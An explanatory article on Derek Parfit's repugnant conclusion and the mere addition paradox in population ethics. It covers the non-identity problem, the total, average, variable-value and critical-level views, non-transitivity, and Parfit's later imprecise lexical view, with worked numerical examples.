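# Parfit's repugnant conclusion and the mere addition paradox

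## What is the repugnant conclusion, and why did Parfit look for a "Theory X"?

The repugnant conclusion is, roughly, the claim that for any large population whose members all have excellent lives, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better, other things equal. It belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with outcomes in which different numbers of people live. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) named the claim and thought we should reject it, but he found that quite modest assumptions about welfare lead to it and that avoiding it is much harder than it looks. His discussion fills Part Four of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to Dancy's British Academy memoir, *Derek Parfit* (2020), the material grew out of a class he taught with James Griffin and Jonathan Glover from 1968 onwards.

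Welfare here means how good a life is, as a whole, for the person who lives it. A life with welfare above zero is worth living, and one below zero is worse than nothing, as it might be for a child who lives a few years in pain that no one can relieve. A life barely worth living has welfare just above zero. Parfit mostly wrote of "the quality of life", because he wanted a phrase broader than happiness or standard of living, and he assumed that such comparisons are always rough (section 122). Exact numbers are therefore only a useful convenience. Let population A be ten billion people at welfare 100, and population Z two trillion people at welfare 1.

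The question is which of these outcomes is better, where "better" describes the outcome and not anyone's conduct. Parfit's example is that it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had not happened, though it was nobody's act (section 130). Such a ranking of outcomes should be transitive, so that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Parfit took transitivity for granted, and it matters a good deal in arguments with several steps.

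### The non-identity problem

Parfit reached the comparison of A and Z through a puzzle about who will exist. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a child a few months later than they did, that child would have been someone else. Parfit deliberately used a weak premise, that a person whose parents had not conceived him within a month of the actual time would in fact never have existed (section 119). Philosophers who disagree about what makes someone the person he is can mostly accept this premise.

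Suppose a woman has a medical condition that will pass within two months. If she conceives a child now, he will have a handicap, but his life will still clearly be worth living. If she waits, she will have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. The healthy child would be a different child, however, so the obvious reason, that waiting would be better for her child, is mistaken. If she waits, the child she would have conceived now will never exist. Since his life would be worth living, her decision to have him is not worse for him, whether or not bringing someone into existence can benefit him. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with choices like this, which lead to worse-off people who would not otherwise have existed.

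The objection may be partly that she violates her child's right to a good start in life, but Parfit argued that this can't be the whole objection. He cited a letter to *The Times* (section 124) from a middle-aged man whose mother had been fourteen when he was born. The man was protesting because a politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. He admitted that his early years had been hard, but said his life was well worth living. A man like that can waive the right, which removes the complaint on his behalf, yet it would still have been better if his mother had waited. Parfit conceded that not everyone in this position would waive the right.

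Parfit supported this with a choice between two medical programmes (section 125). Testing during pregnancy would find women with a treatable condition and save 1,000 children a year from a handicap. Testing before conception would lead some women to wait, so that 1,000 couples a year would have a healthy child instead of a different child with the same handicap. There is money for only one programme. Whichever one the planners drop, the same number of people will have the handicap. Dropping pregnancy testing leaves people whom treatment would have cured, while dropping testing before conception leaves people who would never have existed had the programme gone ahead. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. He reasoned that neither group would be worse off than the other, so the children whom treatment could cure have no stronger claim. He called this the No-Difference View, and reported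 that he knew some people who rejected it and more who shared it.

If that judgement is right, we should compare outcomes by how good the lives in them are, regardless of whose lives they are. Someone who disagrees can hold that a bad effect is worse when it falls on a person who would have existed anyway, but they still need to explain why the woman has any reason to wait.

The same puzzle arises with the use of natural resources. Suppose a community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for three centuries, and leaves its successors with a much lower quality of life than conservation would have allowed. The policy also affects who marries whom and when they have children. Parfit thought that after three centuries, nobody in the community would have existed if it had conserved its resources (section 123). The later people are much worse off than the people who would have lived in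 their place, but they owe their existence to the policy.

For cases in which the same number of people would live either way, Parfit proposed a principle that seems hard to dispute: an outcome is worse if the people in it have poorer lives than the people in the alternative (section 122). Dancy doubts that the non-identity problem is very hard on its own, because we can say that one set of people would be better off than another without saying that anyone gains. But the principle covers only equal numbers. Several more general principles agree with it in those cases but disagree with one another when the numbers differ. Parfit used the name "Theory X" for whichever of them we ought to accept.

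### From the total view to population Z

The simplest candidate is the total view, on which the outcome with the greater sum of welfare is better. Parfit called it the Impersonal Total Principle. He stated it in terms of happiness minus misery for those who think that only happiness counts, and in terms of "whatever makes life worth living" for everyone else (section 130). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out, the total view straightforwardly captures the No-Difference View. On this view, the woman should wait because the healthy child's life would add more to the sum, and it does not matter that he would be a different child.

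When numbers vary, however, a sum can grow while the lives that make it up get worse. An outcome B could have twice as many people as A, each with a life more than half as good. B would have the greater sum, just as two bottles more than half full hold more milk than one full bottle. The same arithmetic applies at each further step, from B to C and eventually to Z, even though the first step may seem tolerable. If A has ten billion people at welfare 100, its total is one trillion. If Z has two trillion people at welfare 1, its total is two trillion, so the total view ranks Z well above A.

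The result does not depend on these figures. As long as lives in Z have positive welfare, some finite number of them will have a greater total than A. If A has *n* people at welfare *w*, its total is *nw*, and Z, at a lower positive level *e*, exceeds that total once it has more than *nw/e* people. With A as above, Z must have more than one trillion people if *e* is 1, and more than a hundred trillion if *e* is 0.01. If the lives in A were ten times better, Z would need ten times as many people.

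Parfit stated the conclusion in section 131, on page 388. For any possible population of ten billion or more people with excellent lives, we can imagine some far larger population that it would be better to have, if nothing else is at stake, even though each of its members has a life barely worth living. The claim is only that *some* larger population would be better. On the total view, half a trillion people at welfare 1 would be worse than A, because their total welfare is only half as great.

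Parfit explains in section 137 why he gave A ten billion people. Many people think that extra lives add value when there are few people, but add little or none once there are billions. If A contained only a handful of people, someone might prefer a larger and poorer population simply because a handful is too few. That reason doesn't apply at ten billion, which is also fairly close to the world's current population. Later writers often leave the figure out. Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, for instance, states the conclusion for any population whose members have very high welfare.

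A life in Z could be barely worth living because its ecstasies just make up for its agonies, or because it is uniformly poor. Parfit asked his readers to imagine the drab kind, with very little happiness in any of the lives. He again used milk as a comparison, noting that the greatest mass of it might be in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop. He did not explain at that point why he chose drab lives, but the choice is sensible. If the people in Z went through agonies, we might recoil from those, and we would learn little from our reaction about whether a larger number of people can make up for a lower quality of life.

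Parfit relied on intuition, not proof, for the claim that Z is worse than A. He wrote that he found the conclusion "very hard to accept", called it intrinsically repugnant, and treated a firm conviction that Z is worse as strong grounds for resisting any principle that ranks Z higher. The strength of this appeal depends on how far we share and trust that intuition.

### Could we simply set the case aside?

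Parfit agreed that nobody will ever have to choose between A and Z, but he considered the choice only technically impossible. A deeply impossible case would require a major change in the laws of nature, including human nature. His example was Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined being who gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that maximising the sum of welfare would mean sacrificing everybody to it. In a world of billions, the monster's life would have to be millions of times better than any life we know, and Parfit doubted that we can imagine such a life even dimly. Z is also a utility monster, but its enormous sum comes from the number of lives rather than the quality of one. We know roughly what a life barely worth living would be like, so we only have to suppose that there are very many such lives and enough resources to support them. This is a good answer to anyone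 who finds the case unintelligible, but it does not settle whether our reactions to a number like two trillion are reliable.

Another objection is that the repugnant conclusion holds only "other things equal", and other things never are equal, so it need not worry us. Parfit replied by asking which other moral principle the arrival of Z would have to break. It might break a principle of justice between generations, if earlier people had lived far better. But we can imagine a history in which every generation lives as the people in Z do. Nobody in it is worse off than anyone else who ever lives, so there is no injustice of that kind, and Z still seems worse than A. Parfit concluded that the total view itself is at fault as an account of beneficence (the part of morality concerned with people's well-being), and that adding principles from another part of morality would not fix it.

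For the same reason, the problem also faces people who reject the utilitarian view that only the sum of welfare matters. Someone who believes in strict rights, special duties to family and friends, and limits to what morality can demand may still think it better that lives go well when none of these considerations applies. This doesn't commit her to adding up welfare, but she does need a view of how A and Z compare and a principle that supports it. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) go further in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, where they say that an adequate moral theory must arguably give welfare some weight when all else is equal. Dancy is attracted to the view that a world like Z would be better but that this gives us no reason to bring it about. That might spare us some unwelcome duties, but it still ranks Z above A, which Parfit could not believe.

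### The forerunners, and what Theory X had to do

Before Parfit, Sidgwick argued in *Methods of Ethics* that when a growing population lowers average happiness, utilitarians must weigh the happiness of the extra people against what the rest lose. Population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as great as possible. Sidgwick thought many utilitarians had overlooked this point. He remarked that it would seem somewhat absurd to common sense, but he attributed the absurdity to the show of exactness, not to accepting lower average happiness in exchange for more people.

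The Cambridge metaphysician J. M. E. McTaggart was blunter in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence*, published posthumously in 1927. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*, he accepted that a universe of millions of barely good lives might be better than one with far fewer splendid lives. He foresaw that certain moralists would find this repugnant, but saw no reason to think them right. Broad (1930), in *Five types of ethical theory*, drew the opposite conclusion. If utilitarianism were true, we would have a duty to enlarge a community even if this made its members less happy, so long as total happiness rose at all, and it seemed perfectly plain to him that this would be wrong. In the 1960s Jan Narveson tried to block the inference by arguing that morality requires us to make people happy, not to create happy people.

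Narveson's proposal shows why Parfit found it hard to find Theory X. If only effects on particular people count, and bringing someone into existence does not benefit that person, then the extra lives in Z are no improvement. But the woman who could wait two months also has no reason to do so for the sake of the healthier child. The total view explains why she should wait, but it also implies the repugnant conclusion. Parfit observed that many theories solve one of these problems only by failing to solve the other. He hoped that Theory X might be simple, but came to think that it would have to give some value both to the quality of lives and to their quantity (section 137).

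By the end of the book, Parfit had four requirements for Theory X (page 443). It must solve the non-identity problem and avoid the repugnant conclusion. It must also solve the mere addition paradox, an argument that reaches much the same conclusion as the total view in small steps, without assuming that view. Finally, it must avoid what Parfit called the absurd conclusion, which threatens theories that limit the value of good lives within any one period but not the badness of wretched ones. On such a theory, a vast population in which one person in ten billion has a life not worth living could be very bad if everyone lived in the same century, but very good if the same lives were spread over many centuries.

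In his concluding chapter, Parfit retold a story about Henry Sidgwick, who said of his own great book that its first word was "Ethics" and its last "failure". Parfit wrote, "I failed to find a theory that can meet these four requirements", but added that he believed others could succeed if they tried. He kept trying too, and Dancy records that he sent his last paper on these problems to its editors on 1 January 2017, hours before he died.

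## How does the mere addition paradox work, and which step can be denied?

In chapter 19 of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit showed that rejecting the total view, on which Z is better than A because it contains more welfare, is not enough to escape the repugnant conclusion. The mere addition paradox also leads towards that conclusion, but it starts from judgements about particular changes, which people tend to share even if they don't want to add up welfare.

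The argument compares A with two other populations, A+ and B:

| Population | People and welfare | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 50 | 1.5 trillion | 75 |
| B | 20 billion at 80 | 1.6 trillion | 80 |

Parfit suggested picturing A+ as the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, and A as a world in which the Americas are uninhabited (section 142). The two groups in A+ do not know of each other, so neither can exploit or neglect the other. He called this kind of difference mere addition, in which one outcome contains extra people whose lives are worth living, who affect no one else, and whose existence involves no social injustice.

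It is hard to see how A+ could be worse than A. The first ten billion people are equally well off in both, and the other ten billion have lives worth living and harm nobody. Anyone who ranks A+ below A has to say it would have been better if those extra people had never lived.

B seems better than A+. Both have the same number of people, but in the change from A+ to B half of them lose 20 and the other half gain 30, so B has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. Parfit supposed that this change would come about through natural events, perhaps over two centuries, so that nobody takes anything from anyone. To deny that the change would be an improvement, we would have to accept what he called the Elitist View, which gives more weight to what happens to the best-off than to what happens to the worst-off. We would then have to apply that view to the actual world, where few of us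 would find it acceptable.

Yet many people also believe that B is worse than A. Everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A, and B's only advantage is its extra people. The three beliefs are inconsistent if betterness is transitive. A+ is worse than B, so if B were worse than A, A+ would also be worse than A, and we have just judged that it is not. An automated prover confirms the inconsistency in *Theory mere_addition_opt*, a formalisation of the paradox for a proof assistant.

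### What follows, and what does not

Transitivity alone implies that B is *not worse* than A. To conclude that B is *better*, we also need full comparability, the assumption that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. "Not worse than" then means "at least as good as". Since B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, B is better than A.

We can repeat this step. If we add twenty billion people at welfare 40 to B and then level everyone at 64, we get C, with forty billion people. Each round doubles the population and lowers welfare by a fifth. After 21 rounds, counting the move from A to B, there are about 21 quadrillion people at welfare 0.92, slightly below the level in Z. With full comparability, this population is better than A, which is the repugnant conclusion.

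Parfit rejected full comparability (section 146). A jury comparing a novelist with two poets could judge the second poet slightly better than the first, yet judge neither poet better or worse than the novelist. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive when the comparison is rough, and C can be worse than A even though C is not worse than B and B is not worse than A. Parfit concluded that the paradox doesn't yet commit us to Z. It does so only if we think mere addition makes an outcome better, rather than just not worse, because then every step is an improvement.

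Some readers suspect a trick because the original people lose something in the move to B. In reply, Parfit imagined that A+ was the actual state of the world in the ninth century and that it never changed into B. Nobody lost anything in this case, but we can still ask whether it was bad that the worse-off group lived, and whether a change to B would have been an improvement. He also pointed out that we can't solve the paradox by reasoning that A+ must be worse than A because it is worse than B. This only rejects one of the three beliefs by assuming the other two, and someone could argue the same way against any of them. If A+ is worse than A, we should be able to see this by comparing those two alone.

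### Does the inequality in A+ make it worse?

The most natural reason for thinking A+ worse than A is that half the people in A+ are much worse off than the rest, through no fault of their own. An egalitarian might appeal to maximin, the principle that the best outcome is the one where the worst-off people are best off. The worst-off people are at 100 in A and at 50 in A+, so A is better according to maximin.

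Parfit replied (section 144) that maximin is plausible when the same number of people exist either way, because the worst-off group can then do better only if more people rise above the old minimum. When numbers differ, the worst-off group can also do better because the people who would have been at the bottom never exist, which does not help them. He imagined every nation except France dying out, leaving the surviving French much worse off. If they were still better off than the poorest nation would have been, maximin would rank this disaster as the better outcome.

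Other egalitarians argue more simply that A+ is worse than A in one way, its inequality, and better in no way unless extra lives have value. Parfit accepted that the inequality is a bad feature, but denied that every way of avoiding it would make the outcome better. He compared inequality with suffering, which nearly every good life contains. It would be better if the people living these lives suffered less, but not if they had never existed. Similarly, it would be better if the extra people in A+ were as well off as everyone else, but not if they had never existed.

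It is not obvious how a feature can be bad without making the outcome that contains it worse. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy (2005) finds two ways to read Parfit here. The first is to ignore the inequality when A is the alternative. The second follows G. E. Moore, who held that a bad part can stay bad without making the whole worse, as when the pain of a just punishment makes a crime and its punishment together less bad than the crime alone. On Moore's account each outcome has a fixed value, so transitivity holds and the paradox remains. On the first reading, the inequality counts only in some comparisons, which puts transitivity in doubt.

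### Raising the original people as well

Someone who is still uneasy about A+ can say only that it is "not worse" than A. Parfit had already tried to rule out this response in 1984 by making the addition coincide with a gain for the people already there (sections 148 and 149). In one version, the Sun is going to become much hotter. Human history could end after two thousand very good years. Alternatively, everyone in those two thousand years could have an even better life, and people could then survive for many thousands of years more in deep caves, where life is worth living but much poorer. To rank the longer history lower, we must think it better that the cave-dwellers never exist, even though everyone who does exist would then have a lower quality of life, a belief Parfit called absurd.

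Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, gave a simpler version of the idea, which uses three worlds. The first has N people at welfare level 100. The second, Raised A Plus, has N people at 101 and a million times as many at 95. The third, which we can call the levelled world, has as many people as Raised A Plus, all at 99.

Raised A Plus seems clearly better than the world we started with, because N people are better off than anyone was before and everyone else has a life nearly as good. The levelled world seems better again, since for each person who loses 2, a million people gain 4. It follows that the levelled world is better than the original one, and by the same reasoning we can go from 99 to 98, and eventually to 1.

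In the original paradox, with A, A+ and B, we only found nothing wrong with adding the extra people. Here N people gain, which is a reason to rank Raised A Plus higher even if extra lives have no value in themselves. Both comparisons therefore give us "better", which is transitive even if some outcomes are not fully comparable, so we cannot avoid the conclusion the way Parfit did in 1984.

The argument is also harder to reject when its steps are small. In a cruder version, Parfit raised N people from 100 to 200, added a million times as many people at 1, and then levelled everyone at 2. He could deny that the last step was an improvement because it would destroy all art, science, deep love and friendship. That objection is much harder to make when the best lives fall only from 101 to 99.

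### Denying transitivity

Larry Temkin proposed a more radical solution in a 1987 article. If "better than" is not transitive, all three judgements about A, A+ and B can be true together.

As Temkin explains in *Rethinking the Good* (2014), whether betterness is transitive depends on what makes outcomes good. If an outcome's goodness depended only on its own features, we could give each outcome a score, and "better than" would be transitive because "higher than" is transitive for numbers. But on what he calls an essentially comparative view, the features that matter to an outcome's goodness can depend on which alternative it is compared with, so it has no single score that applies in every comparison.

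Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, shows how this would dissolve the paradox. The inequality in A+ counts against it when the alternative is B, where the worse-off people would exist and be better off, but not when the alternative is A, where they would not exist. So A+ can be better than A because its total wellbeing is greater, B can be better than A+ because it is more equal and has greater total wellbeing, and A can still be better than B because its lives are so much better.

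This explains the cycle only if equality is what makes B better than A+. If gains of 30 against losses of 20 are enough without it, we still don't know how A can be better than B. Persson raises a related worry about sequences in which every population is perfectly equal and each is larger and slightly worse off than the one before. The same considerations seem to apply to every pair, so he is unconvinced by simply postulating that their relevance changes. He thinks transitivity also fails in these sequences, but because value is imprecise.

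Temkin has other evidence that our judgements form cycles. He asks audiences whether it would be better to suffer a pain for some time or a slightly milder one for two, three or five times as long, and nearly everyone prefers the shorter pain. He then asks them to compare two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of torture, the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. Nearly everyone prefers the second life. These answers conflict if betterness is transitive, because a series of steps, each to a slightly milder but much longer pain, leads from the two years of torture to the extra monthly bite. Temkin estimates that well over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked give these answers. This is good evidence that the judgements are common, though people may misjudge very long periods just as they may misjudge very large populations.

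Giving up transitivity causes problems for choice. Temkin's example is someone choosing among seven cars, who compares two, discards the worse and goes on to the next. This is sensible only if a discarded car can't turn out to be better than one that later beats the current favourite. *Vaulting Intuition* (Voorhoeve 2013) argues that the problem is more than inconvenience. If each of three options is worse than one of the others, a rule against choosing anything worse than an available alternative forbids all three. In Parfit's original paradox we could avoid this by choosing A, as long as A+ is merely not worse than A, rather than better. If we use Raised A Plus instead, and still hold that A is better than the levelled world, every option is worse than another.

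Voorhoeve suggests counting an option as a different one when the alternatives change what is morally relevant about it. "A+ instead of A" and "A+ instead of B" would then be separate options, so the rankings need not form a cycle. This keeps transitivity, but someone choosing among all three populations still needs a further judgement about them together.

Temkin used to claim that transitivity fails, but now says that this was too strong. He thinks that giving up any of the conflicting claims, including transitivity, would have very serious drawbacks.

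### Parfit's last answer: the imprecise lexical view

Parfit kept the transitivity of "better than" and looked for a premise to reject. In the 2016 paper he accepted that any life worth living makes the world better, and that this value does not diminish as more people are added. But he claimed that many people with some high quality of life would be better than *any* number of people whose lives were, in certain ways, much less good. This is a claim of lexical superiority, which means that some amount of one good is better than any amount of another, even though more of the lesser good is always better.

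Parfit supported it with a choice within a single life, between one of the best lives an adult could have and a far longer life with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops. He thought the adult life better however long the other lasted, and many people will agree.

The usual objection is that we can get from the best lives to the poorest in small steps. If the best are lexically superior to the poorest, it seems there must be two neighbouring levels, only slightly different, such that enough lives at one are better than any number at the other. Parfit's reply relies on imprecision. Two things are imprecisely equally good when neither is better, but some third thing is better or worse than one of them without being better or worse than the other. Being a fairly successful writer might not be worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor might not be worse than being a slightly more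 successful writer, even though being the first writer would be worse than being the second. Parfit held that careers, and populations, can differ so much in kind that no exact comparison between them exists, so the imprecision is not just a gap in our knowledge.

If so, neighbouring populations on the way from A to Z can be imprecisely equally good while A is still better than Z. In reply to the argument from Raised A Plus, Parfit accepted that Raised A Plus is better than the original world, but denied that the levelled world is better still. The levelled world has more welfare and more equality than Raised A Plus, but the best things in people's lives are slightly worse. Because these values conflict, he suggested, the two worlds are only imprecisely equally good, so it does not follow that the levelled world is better than the original.

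Parfit admitted that this is not plausible in itself. He replied that we may reject a premise if doing so is less implausible than accepting the conclusion, and he found the repugnant conclusion much harder to believe. This does little to persuade anyone whose intuition about Z is weaker than his. Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, thinks he gave up too much. She proposes parity as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and argues that it lets us keep the plausible thought that a large gain in numbers can make up for a small loss of quality.

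Arrhenius doubts that the values conflict at all. The best things in life get slightly worse for N people, but they can get better for the million times as many who rise from 95 to 99, so quality may also favour the levelled world. He adds that even if we can't say whether one person's slight loss outweighs another's equal or greater gain, the answer should become clear at some point as more people gain. Parfit first attributed imprecision to differences in the number of people, but Arrhenius's criticism led him to revise this view shortly before publication. The earlier view could not have explained imprecision here, because Raised A Plus and the levelled world contain the same number of people.

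### Does a nearly identical conclusion return?

Parfit's answer works only where lives differ in quality. In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo therefore describes a sequence of ever larger populations whose members live exactly as well as the people in A, but for less and less time, until each has a single minute of ecstasy. The populations differ only in their size and the length of their members' lives, and we can measure both precisely. Fanciullo infers that comparing these populations involves no imprecision, and that a large enough population of minute-long lives would be better than A. Parfit thought a conclusion of this kind significantly less repugnant than the repugnant conclusion, because some of the best things in life would still exist.

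But each of these lives could be extended by a hundred drab years, with the minute of ecstasy spread across them at a little over half a second a year. Fanciullo argues that the added years make each life better because they are worth living. By transitivity, the resulting population is better than A, although its members live almost exactly as people do in a drab Z.

A defender of Parfit could deny that adding the drab years improves a life, because they lower its average quality. Fanciullo answers that we would then sometimes have to prefer adding a little torture to a life over adding many drab years, if the torture lowered the average less. The defender could also say that lives with and without the drab years are only imprecisely comparable. Fanciullo replies that imprecision arises when we trade one value for another, but here we only add drab years. Scattering the minute does change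 it, but we could keep the minute whole, and the conclusion would be hardly more attractive.

The beginning of the argument is easier to resist. Fanciullo supposes that each minute-long life is a slice of a life in A, with its memories. But Parfit's examples of the best things in life include deep friendships and bringing up children well, and a person who exists for one minute with memories of raising a child has not raised one. If quality depends on what people do as well as what they experience, shortening a life enough also lowers its quality, and imprecision can arise after all. Someone who thinks that only experience matters can't make this reply.

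Arrhenius reaches Z by another route, which does not depend on very short lives. Sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering might add up to a life barely worth living, even though it contains the best things in life. We can therefore lower welfare from A to this level by adding suffering, without removing those things, so Parfit's appeal to their loss does not block the steps. Parfit mentioned this "roller-coaster" version of Z but set it aside. If we accept that it would be better than A, then we should also accept that a drab population of the same size with slightly higher welfare for everyone would be better than A, since the drab population is surely better than the roller-coaster one.

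Thomas (2016) develops a further objection, based on risk, in *Topics in Population Ethics*. Suppose we can either have ten times as many people as in Z for certain, or take a gamble that gives us A if we win and Z if we lose. If the chance of A is small enough, say one in a hundred, the certain outcome seems better. In that case, A can't be better than Z by more than a hundred times as much as the tenfold population is, or the gamble would be worth taking. But if extra lives don't lose value as the population grows, some still larger population must be better than Z by more than that, and so be better than A.

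Parfit could reply that any chance of A is worth taking, even one in a trillion trillion. Thomas finds this hard to believe, and notes that lexical forms of utilitarianism require us to give up a standard axiom of decision theory. He also does not think that imprecision helps, because one difference in value can be more than a million times another without being any exact multiple of it. If Parfit rejected even such rough comparisons, he would need another explanation of what it means for the value of extra lives not to diminish.

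## Do averages, diminishing value, critical levels or person-affecting views avoid the conclusion?

Parfit's last answer, the imprecise lexical view, put some lives beyond the reach of any number of poorer ones. Most other attempts to avoid the repugnant conclusion change how the welfare of separate lives adds up. Three kinds of view replace the total view's sum with another score, and each ranks A far above Z:

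| View | Score of an outcome | A | A+ | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Sum of welfare | 1 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average | Average welfare | 100 | 75 | 80 | 1 |
| Variable-value | Average welfare × f(n) | 100 | 112.5 | 120 | just under 2 |
| Critical-level | Sum of (welfare − 10) | 900 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | −18 trillion |

In the variable-value row, *n* is the population in tens of billions and f(n) = 2(1 − 2^−n), so f(1) = 1 and f approaches but never reaches 2. Scores are meaningful only relative to others in the same row.

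### The average view

On the average view, an outcome is better if its average welfare per life lived is higher. A is better than Z however many people Z contains, because A's average is 100 and Z's is 1. People who think Z worse than A usually point to how poor the lives in Z are, which the average measures. The first step of the mere addition paradox fails on this view, because the extra people in A+ lower the average from 100 to 75. The view also handles the non-identity problem, since the average is higher if a woman waits and has a healthier child.

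Parfit thought the average view was the wrong way to avoid the repugnant conclusion (section 143). Suppose Adam and Eve have wonderful lives and are the only people who ever live. On the average view, it would be worse if a billion billion other people also lived, with lives almost as good, and took nothing from Adam and Eve. The view also makes the value of having a child depend on how well everyone else in history has lived. If the ancient Egyptians had a very high quality of life, a child born now is more likely to lower the average. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

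Averaging only over the people who live after we act leaves the Egyptians out, but it implies that killing everyone except the best-off would improve the outcome. Averaging over all present and future people avoids this implication, but makes the value of having a child depend on how well people will live in the distant future.

None of these changes helps with the case Parfit called Hell Three. In it, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and sadistic tyrants make them suffer and prevent them from killing themselves. The tyrants truthfully say that if their victims have children, those children will suffer slightly less. On the average view, the victims ought to have children because this would raise the average quality of life.

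Arrhenius later drew attention to a related result, the sadistic conclusion, that it can be better to add some lives of suffering than to add a larger number of lives worth living. If 200 billion people have welfare 100, adding ten billion people at −10 lowers the average to 94.8, but adding 200 billion people at 50 lowers it to 75. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the people who suffer, because there are fewer of them to pull the average down.

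A defender of the average view can add a second principle, that suffering in lives not worth living is always bad and more of it is always worse. Parfit thought any average view would need this. The principle gives the right answer in Hell Three and, with enough weight, also reverses the verdict on the ten billion people at −10. It doesn't change the verdict on Adam and Eve's billion billion companions, because their lives are all good. In that case the defender has to accept that mere addition can make an outcome worse. In *Population axiology*, Greaves observes that many people are willing to accept this on reflection, but she finds it puzzling when the extra people are glad to be alive and hurt nobody.

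### Variable-value views

The average view looks worst when there are very few people. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, discussed the common thought that adding people has more value when the population is small. We go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species, and perhaps something similar holds for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Noah, who on this view had a much stronger obligation to have children after the Flood than we do now.

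A simple version of the idea multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that keeps rising but has a ceiling. Ng discussed a theory of this type in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?* (1989), although he accepted the total view. With the function in the table, A scores 100. A population at welfare 1 scores f(n), which is always below 2, so it can't come near A's score however large it is.

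Here A+ is better than A, which it isn't on the average view, and B is better than both. But mere addition stops being an improvement once there are enough people. Adding twenty billion people at 40 to B lowers the score from 120 to 112.5, and levelling everyone at 64 only brings it back to 120. Another round, ending with eighty billion people at 51.2, lowers it to 102.

Large populations also cause problems for this view, because the function hardly changes at that size and the average determines almost the whole score. In the earlier example, adding ten billion people at −10 gives a score of about 190, while adding 200 billion people at 50 gives about 150, so the sadistic conclusion follows here too. The Egyptians' welfare also again affects whether adding a person makes the world better. Hurka was prepared to accept that adding a good life sometimes makes the world worse. James Hudson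 replied with the case of a hermit who has a good life and never meets anyone. It seems absurd that how well the Egyptians lived could settle whether creating him was right.

*Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (Sider 1991) shows that diminishing value need not lead to the sadistic conclusion. Sider's "geometrism" ranks lives worth living from best to worst and adds their welfare with shrinking weights: u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …, where *r* is slightly greater than 1. Lives with welfare below zero form a separate list, starting with the worst. Geometrism avoids the sadistic conclusion because every good life raises the score and every bad life lowers it. The shrinking weights still put a ceiling on Z's score.

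The drawback of geometrism is that the best-off people count for most. Suppose *r* is so close to 1 that the weights halve only once every ten billion people. If we scale A's score to 100, A+ gets 125 and B gets 120. Geometrism therefore blocks the paradox at the step from A+ to B, where Parfit thought that only an elitist could object. In Greaves's example, moving from two people at 100 and 20 to two people at 60 makes things worse under geometrism. Sider admitted that such results were extreme and did not advocate the view. He also noticed that the problem of the Egyptians returns if someone creates two hermits, because how well the Egyptians lived affects how much each hermit counts relative to the other.

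Other variable-value views can't easily avoid both the repugnant and sadistic conclusions as Sider's geometrism does. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, prove that a large class of these views imply the sadistic conclusion if they avoid the repugnant one. The proof assumes that when enough people at one level of wellbeing join a group, the outcome ranks close to a population entirely at that level. Geometrism violates this condition because it gives the best-off the largest weights no matter how many people join them.

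### The Absurd Conclusion

Parfit himself objected to what the ceiling implies about suffering (section 138). If it applies to bad lives as well as good ones, an outcome with ten billion people at −100 scores −100, and no number of people in the same agony could make an outcome even twice as bad. Parfit found this much less plausible than the repugnant conclusion. He thought that adding a person in extreme agony is always bad, and just as bad however many others are suffering.

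So suppose that only the value of good lives has a limit. The good lives in a century score at most 200, as in the formula above, and each wretched life subtracts 1. A century with ten billion people at 100 and one wretched person scores 99, and a thousand such centuries score 99,000. If all these people lived in the same century, the good lives would score just under 200 and the thousand wretched lives would subtract 1,000, leaving about −800. This difference, which depends only on when the people live, is the Absurd Conclusion that Theory X had to avoid. If each wretched life subtracted less than 1, a larger population would give the same result.

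Applying the ceiling to the whole of history stops dates from mattering. But a history with one group of ten billion and one wretched person would score 99, while a history with a thousand such groups would score about −800, so enlarging a good world in the same proportions could make it bad. Mulgan (2001) argues in *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view?* that Parfit's case against limiting the value of quantity fails, but he then offers a more general objection of his own.

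### Critical levels and the Valueless Level

Critical-level views avoid the Egyptology objection because a life's contribution depends only on how good that life is. Like the total view, they sum over all lives, but they first subtract a fixed critical level, here 10, from each life's welfare. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed views of this type, and the philosopher John Broome has defended one. Each life in Z contributes −9, so Z ranks far below A, and even below an empty world.

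On this view, every step in the first eight rounds of the mere addition argument is an improvement, and these rounds bring everyone down to welfare 16.8. In the ninth round the extra people would be at 8.4, and adding them makes the outcome worse.

That last verdict is the main difficulty, since a life at 8.4 is worth living. It also leads to the sadistic conclusion again. Adding one life at −50 subtracts 60, while adding twenty lives at 5 subtracts 100, so the view ranks adding the life of suffering as better. A defender can reply that both additions are losses, and that on any view that adds up losses, enough small ones will exceed a large one. This explains the arithmetic but not why a life that is good for the person who lives it should be a loss.

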